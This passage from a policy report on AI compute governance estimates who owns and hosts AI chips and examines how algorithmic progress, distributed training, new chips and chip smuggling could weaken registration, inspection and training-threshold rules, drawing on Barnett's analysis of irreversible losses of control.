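| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
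| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The five developers together used about 6.1 million. If Google's 5 million is a quarter of the world's total, the total is about 20 million, and they used less than a third of it. Much of the rest runs recommender systems, search features and other companies' AI products. A government that supervised only these five developers would leave most AI compute unsupervised, although Epoch AI thinks the top developers' share may grow a lot within a few years.

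It is easier to establish who owns AI compute than where it is. In late November 2026, Epoch AI listed 99 large AI data centers with 15.7 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts their share of the world's AI compute at 46%, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%, and warns that sites below 100 megawatts are easy to miss. If 46% is right and the unlisted sites do as much computing per watt, those sites have another 18.4 gigawatts. That is equivalent to about 370 sites of 50 megawatts or 3,700 sites of 5 megawatts, so a national inspectorate could manage the listed sites much more easily than the rest.

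The ranking of the largest sites also depends on whether they are measured by power or compute. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis is first on both, with 1,246 megawatts and 1.48 million H100-equivalents. Amazon's site at New Carlisle has more power than the Stargate site at Abilene (1,037 megawatts against 824) but less compute (818,000 H100-equivalents against about 1.02 million).

### Ten operators, a thousand or a hundred thousand

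The following table is an illustration, not a forecast. It divides 20 million H100s equally among different numbers of operators, each of which both rents out chips and trains models. It uses the earlier assumptions of 1.3 kilowatts per H100, 16-bit precision and 40% utilization. It also assumes that two inspectors spend a week each year on each operator, and that each operator has a 99% chance of screening its customers properly.

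| | 10 operators | 1,000 operators | 100,000 operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s each | 2 million | 20,000 | 200 |
| Server power each | 2,600 MW | 26 MW | 0.26 MW |
| Time for one operator to do 10²⁶ operations | 1.5 days | 146 days | 40 years |
| Full-time inspectors needed | Fewer than 1 | About 45 | About 4,400 |
| Chance that all operators screen properly | 90% | 0.004% | Practically zero |

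If there were only ten operators, a government could station inspectors permanently at every site. A customer refused by one operator would have nine others to try, and a phone call to each could get them to refuse too.

With 1,000 operators, each could train a model above the American threshold in five months. Officials would have to register and test 1,000 possible frontier developers. About ten of the operators would be careless about their customers, and those ten would have 200,000 H100s between them.

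If 100,000 operators held 200 H100s each, none could train such a model alone in a reasonable time. But 200 H100s draw 260 kilowatts, about half the level at which the EU requires reports, and their 3.2 million TPP is well below the 12 million in section 744.24. Most of the rules in earlier sections would not cover any of these operators. They could still run powerful models. The parameters of a top openly available model take up about one terabyte (Barnett 2026, *The Closing Window*). Thirteen H100s can hold that much in memory, so 200 could hold 15 copies.

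Ownership of compute is very unequal. Even if there were a hundred thousand small owners alongside five very large ones, rules aimed at the five would still cover most of the world's compute. Whether that coverage is enough depends on how much an operator can do with a small share, which is changing.

### Less computation for the same ability

Better algorithms don't move any chips, but they let people with fewer chips do more. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. The time it takes to fall by any given factor is:

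> Years = log(factor) ÷ log(yearly gain)

Suppose a model takes 10²⁶ operations today. The table shows how long it would be before the computation needed for the same ability fell to what various smaller groups of H100s can do.

| Computation needed | What can do it | 3 times a year | 10 times a year | 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 325 H100s in 90 days | 4.2 years | 2 years | 1.1 years |
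| 2 × 10²³ | 16 H100s in a year | 5.7 years | 2.7 years | 1.5 years |
| 1.2 × 10²² | One H100 in a year | 8.2 years | 3.9 years | 2.2 years |

At $2.50 per H100-hour, a run of 10²⁴ operations costs about $1.8 million, compared with $176 million for 10²⁶. Thousands of companies and universities can afford the smaller sum. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of clusters larger than 16 H100s, the size in the second row. A cluster at that limit could lawfully go unmonitored and reach today's frontier in three to six years at the two slower rates.

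The range is so wide that a legislator can't tell whether a threshold will last one year or four. The formula also assumes that a small operator knows the best methods, but leading developers keep many of their methods secret. This delays everyone else, though distillation from a published model can shorten the delay. One H100 also has too little memory to train a large model in the usual way, so the last row is the least certain.

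### One training run on many sites

Small operators could also combine their machines. Ordinary training makes this hard because the chips have to exchange their changes to the model after every step. For a model with 200 billion parameters stored at 16 bits, one full exchange moves 400 gigabytes, which takes 53 minutes over a connection of one gigabit per second. The computation in each step takes seconds, so the chips would sit idle nearly all the time.

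Newer methods let each site train alone for many steps before sharing the combined result. If a site does 500 steps of ten seconds each, it works for 83 minutes between exchanges, so the same connection is fast enough. Compressing the changes reduces the traffic further.

A run of 10²⁶ operations would be roughly 1,700 times as large as INTELLECT-1, the 2024 training run distributed across three continents. Even if distributed runs never grew, threefold algorithmic progress each year would close that gap in 6.8 years, and tenfold progress would close it in 3.2 years. Distributed runs will probably grow, since Barnett finds that frontier companies and smaller groups were still publishing more efficient methods in 2026.

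A company can split a training run across several sites and still own all of them. Pilz and colleagues calculate that the leading AI supercomputer would need about 9 gigawatts by 2030 if past trends continued, and suggest that companies may divide training among several locations to get enough power. Four campuses of 2 gigawatts each would still be very visible, and one company would still control the run. The threat to compute rules comes from runs that join many small sites, especially sites with different owners.

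Barnett suggests several ways to respond:

- **Limit memory.** Training commonly needs about 16 bytes per parameter, so a 200-billion-parameter model needs 3.2 terabytes, or 40 H100s. A cluster of 16 has 1.3 terabytes. Its owner would have to divide the model itself among several clusters, which requires exchanges at every step. But the same cluster has enough memory to run a one-terabyte model.
- **Lower the size at which monitoring begins.** This works on any digital chip with a rating, but officials would have to find and visit many more owners.
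- **Watch internet traffic.** Regular transfers of hundreds of gigabytes between the same sites could reveal a run, though Barnett expects competent adversaries might disguise them.
- **Use intelligence agencies** to look for the people and companies involved.

Cloud providers might notice part of a training run. Ansari describes software that recognized AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. But its accuracy falls when a customer spreads the training over several providers, and nobody has systematically tested it against customers who try to hide their training.

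### Do the largest operators stay ahead?

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown have argued that efficiency gains give more people access to abilities that only the largest operators used to have, while also letting the largest operators reach new ones. If a small operator can run 10²⁴ operations and a large one 10²⁶, a hundredfold gain lets the small operator do what the large one could do before, and the large one do what would previously have taken 10²⁸ operations.

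On this view, governments learn about each new danger from a few large companies before it becomes widespread. The table above shows roughly how much notice they would get. A small operator with a hundredth of the compute is 4.2 years behind at the slowest published rate of progress and 13 months behind at the fastest.

In the podcast interview, Heim adds that the leaders' better models could help with defense. For example, by the time criminals can train last year's best hacking model, companies may already have used this year's model to find and fix the flaws the older one exploits. That is plausible for software, which a company can update in days. It is much less reassuring for biological weapons, because even with a better model, people would still have to vaccinate the population.

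This argument, like the one from Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, holds only if more compute keeps bringing more ability. Even if the argument holds, it doesn't make a dangerous ability safer once that ability has spread, so a government would still need defenses that work after that point.

### Who would own a new kind of chip?

Experience with Google's TPUs suggests that a new chip can concentrate ownership of compute. About three quarters of Google's compute comes from chips it designed itself, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, and those chips are a large part of why Google leads the ownership figures. Designing a chip and its software takes many engineers years of work, which is easier to justify for a company with millions of chips than for one with hundreds.

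Large buyers also tend to get scarce chips first. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership estimates reports that Nvidia's four or five biggest customers accounted for about half of its data center revenue. A startup whose new accelerator needed TSMC's best factories would compete for the same limited capacity, and it might sell its whole first year's output to one hyperscaler.

But a chip can spread to more owners once its designer starts selling it. Google kept its TPUs in its own data centers for years and has now agreed to supply them to Anthropic. A chip that used much less electricity would also help small owners, because they could install it in an ordinary building without waiting for a new grid connection.

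A chip that older factories could make would spread ownership most, because many more companies could produce it and no single manufacturer would decide who got it. Analog and optical designs might allow this. Barnett thinks any new way of making AI chips without today's enormous factories is unlikely to arrive soon, because new chip-making processes have historically taken decades to mature.

China shows that a second group of chipmakers doesn't automatically lead to many large owners of compute. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI compute there, at least by rated speed. But Huawei's own data center at Horinger, which uses its Ascend chips, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. So far, Huawei has weakened America's control over the supply of AI chips more than it has changed who holds most of the world's compute.

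The most likely new chip in the next few years is another digital accelerator made by TSMC, and large companies would probably buy most of the supply. A cheap chip made in ordinary factories would be much harder to regulate, but no such chip has yet trained a frontier model.

### Barnett on what governments can't undo

Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks whether governments could still restrain AI development if they later decided they had to. He assumes a system like the treaty Scher and colleagues drafted, with a limit on training compute and monitoring of large clusters. He lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain development and judges how easily they could reverse each one.

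| | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | None | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | Owners defeating the monitoring |
| Training thresholds | Algorithmic progress; new methods and more use of inference | Distributed training; failure of limits on research | None |
| Dangerous models | Developing one; releasing one; releasing one that runs by itself | None | None |
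| Politics | None | Dependence on AI; a more divided world | Company influence; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

The almost impossible cases all involve knowledge or copies of software. A government can buy back or seize chips, although Barnett says distributing them very widely might be irreversible in practice. It can't make researchers forget a better algorithm. It also can't prove to a rival that it has deleted a model, because developers save many copies during training and each copy fits on ordinary storage.

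Concentrated ownership of compute gives governments only limited help, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. As long as no model is catastrophically dangerous, governments can focus on the few operators able to train one. Once such a model's parameters are public, governments would have to monitor everyone able to run it.

Barnett recommends that governments:

- locate existing chips, prevent smuggling and require new chips to report where they are
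- limit direct sales to small buyers, who would rent from clouds instead
- use export controls on chip-making equipment to keep manufacturing concentrated
- pay for research on monitoring that can distinguish training from inference
- require developers to report capabilities, incidents and stocks of hardware, possibly with resident inspectors
- begin talks with rivals, especially between the United States and China, and exchange information about large data centers

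He believes these steps would cost relatively little today, and that governments should take them early because nobody can tell in advance when it will be too late. But the cost would fall unevenly. A university that wanted its own 50 accelerators might have to rent from Amazon indefinitely, and chip companies would lose customers.

Barnett's recommendation on small buyers also conflicts with his concern that the growing influence of AI companies threatens restraint. Sending more customers to the largest clouds would make companies such as Google richer and harder to regulate. A government could reduce the conflict by promoting smaller, independent clouds that don't develop models, and 50 of them would still be few enough to inspect.

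He also acknowledges that his measures matter less to governments that need less certainty, such as those relying on legal liability or company safety reports. California, for example, can require a safety framework from OpenAI without knowing where every chip in the world is.

### Slow decline and sudden failure

Registration would gradually become less effective as the number of operators grew. If 50 of the 1,000 developers required to register failed to do so, officials would still know about the other 950. A register can also hold many entries, as China's does, although officials would check each one less carefully.

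Inspections would also become less effective only gradually if inspectors chose sites at random. If they had enough staff to visit 10% of sites a year, an operator that broke the rules for five years would have a 41% chance of being visited. That may be enough to deter a company that fears a large fine. A spending test or a team of evaluators inside each company would cover a smaller share of developers each year, but would still be useful for those it covered.

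Thresholds based on the size of a site can fail much faster. In the illustration, ten equal operators would all exceed Executive Order 14110's threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second. If the same chips were split equally among 200 operators, each would have 100,000 H100s, just under the threshold when counting 16-bit operations, and none would have to report. Real operators differ in size, so they would fall below the threshold one at a time, but each would lose all its duties at once when it did.

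Customer screening helps officials understand the market and lets providers refuse dangerous customers. Officials lose information only gradually as fewer providers keep records, because each provider's records are useful even if others keep none. Refusing a dangerous customer works only if every provider with enough chips also refuses, so it fails as soon as one large provider opens outside the system, however many providers remain inside it.

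A ban on large training runs is the most fragile rule, because it depends on the number of untracked chips, not their share. If governments tracked 99% of 20 million H100s, the other 200,000 could do 10²⁶ operations in about 15 days. Epoch AI cites researchers who estimate, with considerable uncertainty, that smugglers brought more than 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s into China in 2024. If one developer gathered those chips into a single cluster, they could do 10²⁶ operations in about three months, even if they were all the slower A100s.
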